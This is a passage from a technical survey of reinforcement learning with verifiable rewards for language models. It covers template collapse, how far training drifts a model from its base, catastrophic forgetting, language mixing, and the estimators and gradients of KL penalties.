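A policy can also lose variety between problems. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, studied agents that reason before each action and found that their reasoning could turn into a template that hardly depended on the situation. They call this template collapse. For inputs *X* and reasoning texts *Z*,

$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X)$$

The last term, which ordinary entropy logs record, measures how much the reasoning varies for a given input. The mutual information *I*(*X*;*Z*) measures how much can be inferred about the input from the reasoning. An agent that varies its wording but writes the same kinds of text for every input has high entropy and almost no mutual information.

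To detect this during training, Wang, Gui and colleagues calculate the policy's probability of generating each reasoning text from every prompt in the batch. If the reasoning depends on its prompt, the prompt that produced it should usually give the highest probability. If the reasoning were the same template for every prompt, it would be matched to the right one only by chance, which is 1.6% of the time with 64 prompts. The calculation uses existing rollouts and needs no second model.

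Across the runs, a version of mutual information had a rank correlation of +0.39 with final performance, while entropy had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. Mutual information is the better predictor, though it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Wang, Gui and colleagues trace template collapse to prompts on which all responses earn similar rewards. The learning signal on these prompts is weak, so KL penalties and entropy bonuses, which act regardless of content, outweigh it. When they sorted prompts by reward variance, the task gradient grew with variance while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms stayed flat. To counter the collapse, they rank the prompts in each batch by reward variance and keep the highest-ranked ones until these account for a set share of the total variance. This made reasoning depend more on the input and improved performance in planning, mathematics,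 web navigation and programming.

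## How far training moves a model from its starting point

How much variety a policy loses does not determine how far it moves from its base model. KL drift measures this movement, but researchers calculate it in so many ways that figures from different papers often cannot be compared.

### What a drift figure depends on

KL drift for a whole response is the sum of the divergences at every token position, and the per-token figure is that sum divided by the response length. A drift of 20 nats per response is 0.04 nats per token if responses have 500 tokens and 0.005 if they have 4,000, so the per-token figure can fall just because responses are getting longer.

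The KL divergence also depends on which model comes first. RLVR papers mostly put the policy first, while most of the forgetting studies below put the base model first.

Researchers also differ in which prompts they use to measure drift. Some use prompts from the new task, and others use unrelated benchmarks or tasks from earlier training. This choice can affect how much drift they find, because a model trained on mathematics may change its answers to mathematics problems a lot and its answers about history hardly at all.

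A few papers don't use KL at all. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. Swapping the two distributions doesn't change the result. The divergence never exceeds 0.693 nats, so it stays finite even when the software keeps only the most likely tokens. KL can become infinite in that case.

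### The smallest drift that makes a model always correct

Suppose the base model π<sub>0</sub> answers a prompt correctly with probability *p*, and training produces a policy π that is always correct. The policy then gives probability only to correct responses. Among those, the base model's own distribution is π<sub>0</sub>(*y* | correct) = π<sub>0</sub>(*y*)/*p*, so

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{p\,\pi_0(y\mid\text{correct})}=D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid\text{correct})\big)+\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

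The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only if the policy produces the correct responses in the same proportions as the base model. The smallest possible drift is therefore ln(1/*p*), which *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves in this form. Sampling from the base model and discarding the wrong responses achieves this minimum.

At *p* = 0.25, the minimum is 1.39 nats for the whole response, or about 0.0007 nats per token over 2,000 tokens. It is 0.11 nats at *p* = 0.9 and 4.6 nats at *p* = 0.01. Raising the pass rate from *p* to some *q* below 100% costs less:

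$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

Going from 25% to 90% takes at least 0.95 nats.

Such a small drift can greatly improve accuracy because it can be concentrated in a few tokens. Suppose a 2,000-token solution contains two tokens where the base model is equally likely to choose a path that works or one that doesn't. It must choose correctly both times, so it succeeds a quarter of the time. Training it to always choose the working path makes it always correct and adds 2 × 0.693 = 1.39 nats of KL drift, with the other 1,998 tokens unchanged.

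Any drift beyond the minimum comes from changes that were not needed to make responses correct, such as settling on one wording. A policy that always gives the same response *y* has a drift of ln(1/π<sub>0</sub>(*y*)). If that response has 500 tokens and the base model's negative log-probability averages 0.3 nats per token, the drift is 150 nats.

### Drift in real runs

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) reports KL for models trained with GRPO and with two forms of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate given responses. In ordinary SFT, the responses come from the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In Self-SFT, they are correct responses that the model itself wrote before training.

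The training tasks were following instructions (IFEval), answering general-knowledge questions (MMLU), and combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown). The table shows the KL divergence in nats, with the base model as the first argument, and the average drop in accuracy on other tasks in percentage points. Both base models were already instruction-tuned.

| Base model | Task | GRPO: KL | GRPO: drop | Self-SFT: KL | Self-SFT: drop | SFT: KL | SFT: drop |
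|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | IFEval | 2.6 | 1.6 | 52.4 | 6.9 | 61.1 | 26.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MMLU | 4.1 | 0.3 | 39.3 | 34.6 | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Countdown | 70.6 | −0.6 | 796.7 | 25.3 | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | IFEval | 1.5 | 0.6 | 25.0 | 3.0 | 47.8 | 6.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | MMLU | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 14.0 | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 34.9 | 0.9 | 896.1 | 19.5 | 846.6 | 29.5 |

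The paper doesn't give the unit, but hundreds of nats per token would be implausible, so these are presumably figures per response.

GRPO's drift is about the size of the theoretical minimum on IFEval and MMLU but much larger on Countdown, at 35 to 71 nats. When the base model is the first argument of the KL divergence, the minimum drift for a final pass rate of *q* is always below ln(1/(1 − *q*)), which is 4.6 nats even at 99%. Most of the drift on Countdown must therefore come from changes that weren't needed for accuracy. These runs made only two passes through the data and included a KL penalty, so they don't show how far a long mathematics run without a penalty would drift.

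Self-SFT's measured drift reached 896 nats, which is surprisingly large because perfect imitation of the base model's correct responses would give the smallest possible drift. The model saw at most five responses per prompt and trained on them twice, so it probably memorised those particular responses instead of learning the distribution they came from.

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) finds that most ordinary fine-tuning settings stay within 0.3 nats per token. That limit is more than 400 times the 0.0007 nats in the example.

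### Where the drift is

*Sparse but Critical* compares Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, one with DAPO and one with SimpleRL, a more constrained GRPO recipe. On AIME 2024 responses, the trained models' next-token distributions were nearly identical to the base model's at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and 98% for SimpleRL. SFT changed the distribution at many more positions. Divergence was highest at the start of a response and rose slightly again near the end, where the model formats its answer.

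Even where the distributions differed clearly, the trained model's most probable token was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% of the time for SimpleRL.

The Qwen team then tested whether these few positions explain the gain in accuracy. They let the base model write each solution but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two models diverged by more than a threshold. With SimpleRL, changing an average of 38 tokens per response, or about 4%, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's level. Reproducing DAPO's larger gain took about 280 tokens. In the opposite test, 29 tokens from the base model were enough to lower SimpleRL's accuracy to 8%. Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a reader but still led to different solutions.

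Measuring changes in a model's weights is a poor substitute for measuring its outputs. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning had left 47% to 86% of the weights unchanged in public models, compared with 2% to 60% for SFT. But Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the unchanged weights in their own runs to bfloat16, a number format too coarse to record very small updates. With a finer format, their models performed the same, but the updates were no longer sparse.

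### RL's Razor

Drift matters because training on a new task can damage skills the model already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how much forgetting reinforcement learning and SFT cause. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7B robot-control model on picking up a can. For SFT, they used mathematics solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and chemistry answers from GPT-4o. They used no KL penalty in the reinforcement learning.

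The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) at similar accuracy on the new task. To measure forgetting in the language models, they used six unrelated benchmarks, covering areas such as common sense, factual knowledge and programming. Reinforcement learning left these scores nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them substantially. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with large losses on the unrelated benchmarks.

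Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the base and trained models, KL(base ‖ trained), measured on the new task. The much-quoted R² of 0.96 for this relation comes from a small image classifier that first learned to recognise handwritten digits and clothing, then trained further only on telling even digits from odd ones. Forgetting was measured as its loss of accuracy on clothing. In the language-model experiments, R² was 0.71.

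The toy experiment also allowed a more direct test, because any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many sets of labels were equally accurate. When the researchers chose the labels closest to the network's existing predictions, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the training target matters more than the algorithm. The direction of KL mattered less in this experiment, since calculating it with the trained model first still gave an R² of 0.93.

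To find out why reinforcement learning drifts less, they trained on the chemistry task with four methods:

| Method | Responses come from | Learns from wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current policy | Yes |
| REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | Current policy | No |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes |
| SFT | Other models | No |

The two on-policy methods reached the same accuracy with much less drift and forgetting. Learning from wrong responses made little difference. On-policy methods drift less because they can only reinforce responses the policy already produces, so they tend to find a solution close to the starting model. SFT pulls the model towards whatever responses it is given, however unlikely the model was to produce them.

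Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest drift. The proof requires each step to fit the policy almost perfectly to its current correct responses, with errors that shrink fast enough. Ordinary gradient steps are much smaller and, as the previous section showed, increase the share of whichever correct solution is already more common. This change in proportions makes the drift exceed the minimum. The theorem explains a tendency towards nearby solutions but does not show that real training reaches the nearest one.

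### How well KL predicts forgetting

Chen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Countdown, SFT gained 25.5 points on that task but lost 36.4 on other tasks, while GRPO gained 60.4 with no loss on the others. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most settings, so they too attribute the difference to on-policy data. Generating new training responses at the start of each pass was enough to prevent most of the forgetting in SFT.

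However, they found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting across all their models, methods and tasks, so a linear fit on KL explains 27% of the variation in forgetting. In the table above, GRPO always has both the smallest KL and the smallest drop, but of the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger KL forgot less in four of the six rows. KL also predicts forgetting poorly across tasks. Qwen lost 0.9 points after drifting 34.9 nats on Countdown with GRPO, but 14.0 points after drifting only 3.0 nats on MMLU with Self-SFT.

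Pooling the tasks may make the relation look weaker than it is, because KL is many times larger on Countdown than on the other two tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues compared models trained on the same task. Even so, the reversals within a task suggest that KL is better for distinguishing on-policy from off-policy training than for ranking off-policy methods.

Results from 2026 are mixed. *GFT* (2026) supports the original claim. In its experiments, SFT moved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B furthest from its base model and caused the most forgetting, while GRPO kept it close and largely preserved earlier skills. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues found the opposite relation in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, where the reinforcement-learning model had a larger KL than the SFT model but kept more of its earlier skills. However, they measured KL on the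 benchmarks for earlier skills instead of the new task, and started reinforcement learning from the SFT model, so this isn't a direct test of the claim.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown. With evolution strategies, accuracy on a common-sense benchmark fell by about 10% from its peak and kept falling after Countdown accuracy had levelled off, whereas with GRPO it was stable. They attribute the difference to the weight changes, which were about 1,000 times larger with evolution strategies and spread over much more of the model. In the toy experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, though, the size of the weight changes predicted forgetting much less well than KL did. Evolution strategies preserved pass@k in the mathematics experiments described earlier, so a method can keep a model's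 range on one subject while damaging its skills in another.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) tested the relation between KL and forgetting in models that learn new facts from documents, without reinforcement learning. Across eight combinations of model, document set and benchmark, the correlation ranged from −0.55 to +0.54. Each correlation is based on only about six models, so even the largest could be due to chance. The results don't refute the relation, but they give no sign that it holds for this kind of training.

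SFT does not always cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned two models on solutions from Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-12B-IT forgot broadly, but Qwen3-14B-Base, which is from the same family as the teacher, beat the reinforcement-learning models on a science test outside the training data. This fits the idea that models forget more when the training data is further from what they would write themselves.

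### Training on several tasks in turn

Reinforcement learning can still cause forgetting, especially over a series of tasks. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model, on five tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. With GRPO, average accuracy on the five tasks fell from 59.3%, measured on each task just after training on it, to 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With SFT, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. GRPO also lowered the average score on eleven general benchmarks from 59.5% to 53.1%.

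Their explanation is that drift on the current task reveals little about drift on earlier ones unless the tasks are similar. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, they prove that

$$\text{loss of accuracy on an old task}\ \le\ \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}}$$

where *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the divergence per response on the old task's prompts, with the old policy first. The bound is loose. A drift of 1.39 nats allows a loss of up to 83 points, and guaranteeing a loss below 5 points would require a drift of at most 0.005 nats.

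Luo and colleagues therefore penalise changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. With this method, average accuracy fell only from 69.7% to 67.3%. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights hardly helped.

By contrast, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting when robot-control models learn a series of tasks by reinforcement learning, and heavy forgetting when they learn by SFT instead. Luo and colleagues deliberately chose recent tasks that were unfamiliar to their model, which may partly explain why the two studies differ. In a toy simulation by Chen and colleagues, a model trained by reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new task was far from what it already did.

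A model can even forget how to solve problems from the task it is training on. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) describes problems that a model solved in every rollout at one point in RLVR training and failed later. These losses are hard to see in average accuracy, which still rises as long as the model learns to solve more problems than it forgets.

### Language mixing

The best-known visible sign of drift is switching languages while reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero often did this within a single response, and its reasoning was hard to read. The reward depended only on the answer and the tags around the reasoning, so it did not discourage switching languages.

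DeepSeek changed its training for R1 by first fine-tuning the base model on thousands of long, readable solutions and then adding a reward for keeping to one language. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's finding that this reward caused "a slight degradation" in performance, which the company accepted for readability.

Reinforcement learning seems to amplify the base model's existing tendency to mix languages. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares successive versions of DeepSeek's models and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems in English and Chinese. Models trained with RLVR mixed languages most, followed by pretrained models, then models trained with SFT and human feedback. But in the Qwen2.5-7B runs by Deng and colleagues, fewer responses mixed languages as training went on, perhaps because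 that model's mixed responses were more often wrong.

Reinforcement learning can change the language a model reasons in. In *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), models trained this way on Chinese or German problems stopped reasoning in those languages, with a measured language consistency of 0.0%. Adding a reward for consistency raised the German figure to as much as 99.9% but lowered accuracy. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) finds that under GRPO, reasoning reverts to the language that dominated pretraining, and performance in less common languages drops sharply.

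The reward was only a partial remedy, as *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that R1 still mixed languages. When the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese, smaller models trained on R1's outputs mixed languages more than the models they started from. Mixing can also be useful, since restricting the reasoning to Latin or Chinese script improved accuracy on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how common mixing is in newer ones.

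## Penalising KL divergence from a reference model

The most direct way to limit drift is to subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty was already standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, but since 2025 many RLVR recipes have dropped it. Its effect depends on its strength, the KL estimator, and how recent the reference model is.

### The best policy under a penalty

For each prompt, the trainer maximises

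$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where *R*(*y*) is the reward of response *y*. To find the optimum, define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Writing π<sub>ref</sub> in terms of π\* turns the objective into

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

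The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is largest when π = π\*. The best policy is therefore the reference distribution with each response reweighted by exp(reward/β).

If correct responses earn 1 and wrong ones 0, every correct response gets the same factor, *e*<sup>1/β</sup>. A reference pass rate of *p* then becomes

$$q=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

| Pass rate of reference | β | Best pass rate under the penalty | KL from reference (nats per response) |
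|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 47.5% | 0.118 |
| 25% | 0.1 | 99.99% | 1.385 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.27% | 0.001 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 95.7% | 6.43 |

With β = 1, the penalty keeps the policy's accuracy below 50% on problems it solved a quarter of the time before training. With β = 0.1, the penalty barely lowers accuracy on the same problems and lowers it by only a few percentage points on much harder ones. In every row, the correct responses keep the same proportions relative to one another, as in Dang and colleagues' result.

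RLVR recipes that keep the penalty often use a β of 0.001 or less. At that strength the formula sets no practical limit on accuracy, because *e*<sup>1000</sup> would outweigh even a pass rate of one in a billion. GRPO weakens the penalty further by dividing rewards by their standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 for rewards of 0 and 1.

But real training also produces drift that accuracy doesn't require. This drift adds up over long responses, so a coefficient that gives a negligible penalty on short answers can give a large one on long answers. A drift of 0.03 nats per token over 10,000 tokens totals 300 nats. The penalty is then 0.3 at β = 0.001, nearly a third of the reward for a correct answer, and 0.03 at β = 0.0001.

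### Three ways to estimate KL

For a sampled token, let *u* = π<sub>ref</sub>/π<sub>θ</sub> be the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. The three common estimators are

$$k_1=-\ln u,\qquad k_2=\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln u)^2,\qquad k_3=u-1-\ln u$$

Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The true KL is 0.037 nats.

| Sampled token | *u* | *k*<sub>1</sub> | *k*<sub>2</sub> | *k*<sub>3</sub> |
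|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely (0.9) | 0.889 | 0.118 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Unlikely (0.1) | 2 | −0.693 | 0.240 | 0.307 |
| Average under the policy | | 0.037 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.243 | 0.070 | 0.090 |

*k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>3</sub> are unbiased estimators of the KL divergence, while *k*<sub>2</sub> is slightly biased. GRPO uses *k*<sub>3</sub>, and *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the usual reasons, which are that it is less noisy than *k*<sub>1</sub> and never negative. The lower noise depends on the policy being close to the reference model. If the policy gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the reference gives each 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.66 for *k*<sub>1</sub> and 0.67 for *k*<sub>3</sub>.

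### Why a correct estimate can give a wrong gradient

PPO usually includes the KL estimate in the reward, which is held constant when computing gradients, whereas GRPO includes it in the loss and differentiates it.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that neither placement is correct for every estimator. The average of an estimate *k* depends on the policy in two ways, through the value of *k* and through which tokens the policy samples. Its gradient therefore has two terms:

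$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[k]=\mathbb{E}[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta]$$

Putting *k* in the loss gives only the first term, because automatic differentiation does not pass through the sampling. Putting it in the reward gives only the second.

For the two-token example, the table gives the average gradient of each penalty with respect to the likely token's logit. The correct value is 0.073. A positive gradient means that the penalty lowers this logit, which moves the policy back towards the reference.

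| Estimator | In the loss | In the reward |
|---|---|---|
| *k*<sub>1</sub> | 0 | 0.073 |
| *k*<sub>2</sub> | 0.073 | −0.021 |
| *k*<sub>3</sub> | 0.100 | −0.027 |

In the loss, *k*<sub>1</sub> has no effect on average. The reference model's probability is a constant, so the gradient of *k*<sub>1</sub> is just the gradient of ln π<sub>θ</sub>, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla\ln\pi_\theta]=\sum_a\pi_a\frac{\nabla\pi_a}{\pi_a}=\nabla\sum_a\pi_a=\nabla 1=0$$

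This KL term applies the same downward push to the log-probability of every sampled token, regardless of the probability the reference model assigns to it. These pushes cancel only on average, so the term still adds noise to the gradient, and a larger β adds more.

In this example, using *k*<sub>3</sub> in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference. The unlikely token has the largest *k*<sub>3</sub> because it is less likely under the policy than under the reference. Subtracting *k*<sub>3</sub> from the reward penalises sampling this token, which makes it even less likely.

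In the loss, *k*<sub>3</sub> at least pushes the policy back towards the reference model, but Shah and colleagues show that it follows the gradient of a different quantity, the token-level KL with the reference model first, averaged over texts that the policy writes. That direction of KL penalises the policy much more heavily for abandoning tokens. If the reference probabilities of two tokens are 0.9 and 0.1 and the policy has moved to 0.999 and 0.001, *k*<sub>3</sub> in the loss pulls back with an average gradient of 0.099, while the correct gradient is only 0.005. GRPO's penalty may therefore protect rare tokens better than the objective it is supposed to implement.

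*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) confirms that using *k*<sub>2</sub> in the loss gives an unbiased gradient when sampling is on-policy, even though the value of *k*<sub>2</sub> is biased. The paper introduces an estimator called *k*<sub>3+</sub>, which has the value of *k*<sub>3</sub> and the gradient of *k*<sub>2</sub>. When applied token by token, *k*<sub>3+</sub> still leaves out each token's effect on the divergence of later tokens. Subtracting the whole response's total *k*<sub>1</sub> from the reward includes that effect.

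### What the choice did in training

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. They made one on-policy update per batch, limited responses to 1,024 tokens, and tried β values from 0.05 to 1. They used the starting model as the reference throughout.

| Configuration | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| *k*<sub>1</sub> in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of β |
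| *k*<sub>3</sub> in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| *k*<sub>3</sub> in the loss | Biased | Stable |
| *k*<sub>1</sub> in the reward | Correct | Stable |

Of the two stable configurations, *k*<sub>1</sub> in the reward performed better than *k*<sub>3</sub> in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored a relative 6% higher with it on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the relative gains were 16% in mathematics and 4% in the sciences. The better configuration also had lower entropy, so preserving entropy does not explain its lead.

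The bias may be only part of the explanation, because a comparison at equal β could also partly measure penalty strength. As the examples show, *k*<sub>3</sub> in the loss can restrain the policy more than *k*<sub>1</sub> in the reward at the same β, and Shah and colleagues found that weaker penalties gave higher accuracy in both configurations. In a further test with Qwen, they put each estimator in both the reward and the loss, which restores the missing term. Both versions beat *k*<sub>3</sub> in the loss alone, but either the restored term or a difference in penalty strength could explain this.

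The same experiments give little reason to use a penalty at all in on-policy training. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to predict the inputs and outputs of code, the run without a penalty did best. But their smallest on-policy β was fifty times the 0.001 used in Skywork's experiment, so they did not test whether a very weak penalty helps.

The result was different when training used old data. Shah and colleagues trained the Qwen3 model asynchronously on Countdown, the arithmetic task, at three levels of delay between generating a response and learning from it. With β = 0.005, either *k*<sub>1</sub> in the reward or *k*<sub>3</sub> in the loss stabilised otherwise unstable training. Training Qwen2.5-7B on MATH with delayed data gave the same pattern.

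*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) also reports that GRPO needed a KL term when the reward came only at the end of a task. Without one, its error rose during training. But the models were trained from scratch, and the penalty measured distance from the policy that had generated the responses, not from a fixed reference. Such a penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round of updates but not how far it drifts in total, much like the penalty in KL-Cov.

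### DeepSeek's correction

None of these gradients is exact when the responses come from an older policy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects *k*<sub>3</sub> by multiplying it by the probability ratio that GRPO already calculates:

$$k_3'=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,(u-1-\ln u)$$

The ratio adjusts for the age of the sample, but it also repairs the gradient at the first update, when the ratio is still 1. The optimiser now differentiates the ratio as well as *k*<sub>3</sub>, which brings back the missing second term. In the two-token example, 0.100 − 0.027 gives the correct 0.073. Working through the algebra for any token,

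$$\nabla k_3'=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\ln\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta$$

DeepSeek was mainly concerned about tokens to which the policy gives a much lower probability than the reference does. Suppose the reference gives a token probability 0.1 and the policy gives it 0.0001. Uncorrected *k*<sub>3</sub> multiplies the token's log-probability gradient by 1 − *u* = −999 whenever the policy samples it. The corrected version multiplies the gradient by the probability ratio times ln(0.001) ≈ −6.9. According to DeepSeek, the large weights produce noisy updates that build up, lower the quality of later samples and destabilise training.

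The correction could let entropy fall further at the same β, because it removes the rare, very large updates that make GRPO's penalty so effective at preserving tokens the policy has nearly stopped sampling. DeepSeek introduced the correction along with three other stabilising changes, so its separate effect is hard to judge. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) uses the same corrected term.

### The case for dropping the penalty

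*DAPO* omits the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to write long reasoning must move far from its starting point. Reinforcement learning from human feedback aims to adjust a model's behaviour without changing it much, but *DAPO* starts from a pretrained model that solves almost no AIME problems. The argument is plausible, but none of the steps in *DAPO*'s sequence of improvements tests it. Even if large changes are necessary, some may not be useful. As the previous section showed, a policy can become much more accurate with very little drift.

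He et al. at Skywork provide more direct evidence. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with β = 0.001 and *k*<sub>3</sub> in the loss, using the original model as the reference. They then ran a second stage from that checkpoint with a 16,000-token limit, once with the same penalty and once without it. With the penalty, the policy moved rapidly back towards the reference, KL fell almost to zero, and accuracy on AIME 2024 no longer improved significantly. They therefore set β to zero for all their released models.

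The reference in the second stage was still the model from before the first stage, so the penalty opposed what the policy had already learned. The experiment is good evidence against keeping an old reference at this penalty strength, but it is weaker evidence about a smaller penalty or a newer reference, neither of which He and colleagues compared. Response length may also have contributed, since the R1-distilled models average more than 10,000 tokens on AIME 2024 problems, and over that many tokens small changes per token can add up to a large penalty.

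Some trainers drop the penalty because it requires a second copy of the model in memory and an extra pass over every response. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics, says the policy and reference model did not fit together on the two available H100 GPUs.

### NVIDIA's eight runs

The best-known case for keeping the penalty is *Scaling Up RL*, an NVIDIA report by Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025). They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for about 16,000 GPU hours on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They set the penalty coefficient β to 0.0001, a tenth of Skywork's, and used the *k*<sub>3</sub> estimator, an upper clip range of 0.4 and a sampling temperature of 1.2.

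They also did a hard reset whenever validation scores dropped or stopped improving, replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and clearing the optimiser's state. They did this because they had seen the KL term come to dominate the loss and shrink the policy's updates.

| Run | Main change | Response length | Validation scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four kinds of task, limit of about 8,000 tokens | Fell, then rose | Rose, then worsened near the end |
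| 2 | Hard reset, same settings | Roughly stable | Kept improving |
| 3 | Instruction-following data added | Jumped at the end, as the model repeated answers without stopping | Training continued until the jump in length |
| 4 and 5 | Penalty for responses that don't end properly | Fell slightly | Gains levelled off near the end |
| 6 and 7 | 32 responses per prompt instead of 16, two hard resets | Rose again | Improved |
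| 8 | Limit of 16,000 tokens, back to 16 responses | Adapted quickly to the new limit | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

KL is harder to track across runs than length or accuracy because every reset returns it to zero. Within a run, it was still a useful warning sign because it sometimes rose suddenly as progress stalled.

NVIDIA compared entropy under four separate settings. Under GRPO without a penalty, entropy dropped sharply early on and stayed low. A penalty with β = 0.0001, Clip-Higher, and Skywork's adaptive entropy bonus each partly reduced the fall. Liu and colleagues combined the penalty with Clip-Higher because the adaptive bonus required careful tuning of its target. It is surprising that such a small coefficient had a visible effect, but it would make sense if *k*<sub>3</sub> in the loss strongly counteracts updates that push a token's probability toward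 zero.

The final model improved on its starting point by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from learning the required answer format, which the original model did not follow. These gains show that long training can work with a weak penalty and resets, but NVIDIA did not repeat the whole sequence without the penalty, so they don't show that it is necessary.

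The benefit of resetting the reference is also uncertain. When NVIDIA extended the first run without a reset, scores on Codeforces, a programming benchmark, dropped sharply, whereas performance kept improving after the reset. But a hard reset also clears the optimiser state, which alone might have fixed some of the problems, and NVIDIA often changed the data, the reward or the number of responses between runs.

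Resets also change what the penalty means. If training reaches the penalised optimum before each reset, the policy after *n* intervals is

$$\pi_n(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{nR(y)/\beta}$$

which is the optimum for a single run with β/*n*. R1-Zero's training, with its regularly replaced reference, had 26 such intervals. With regular resets, then, the penalty limits how fast the policy moves and places almost no limit on how far it eventually goes. This largely removes the conflict with *DAPO*'s argument.

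### Whether the penalty suits models that already reason

NVIDIA suggests that the disagreement arises because the arguments against the penalty apply mainly to pretrained models that must still learn to write long reasoning, while its own model could do so from the start and had more worth preserving.

There is some theoretical support for this. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, study models that must find a path between two points in a network. They prove that with a penalty of strength λ, training settles where the probability of each next step is either zero or

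$$q_k\propto q^{\text{base}}_k\,e^{p_k/\lambda}$$

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the chance that step *k* leads to a valid path. This is the reweighting formula again, applied to single steps.

Suppose two next steps always lead to a valid path and all others fail. A capable starting model gives the two good steps probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and a weak one gives them 0.2 and 0.01. After training with a penalty weight of λ = 0.5, the capable model chooses a good step 99% of the time and the weak one only 66% of the time. Each model keeps its original ratio between the good steps, which is two to one for the capable model and twenty to one for the weak one. The penalty therefore preserves variety when the starting model is capable but limits learning when it is weak.

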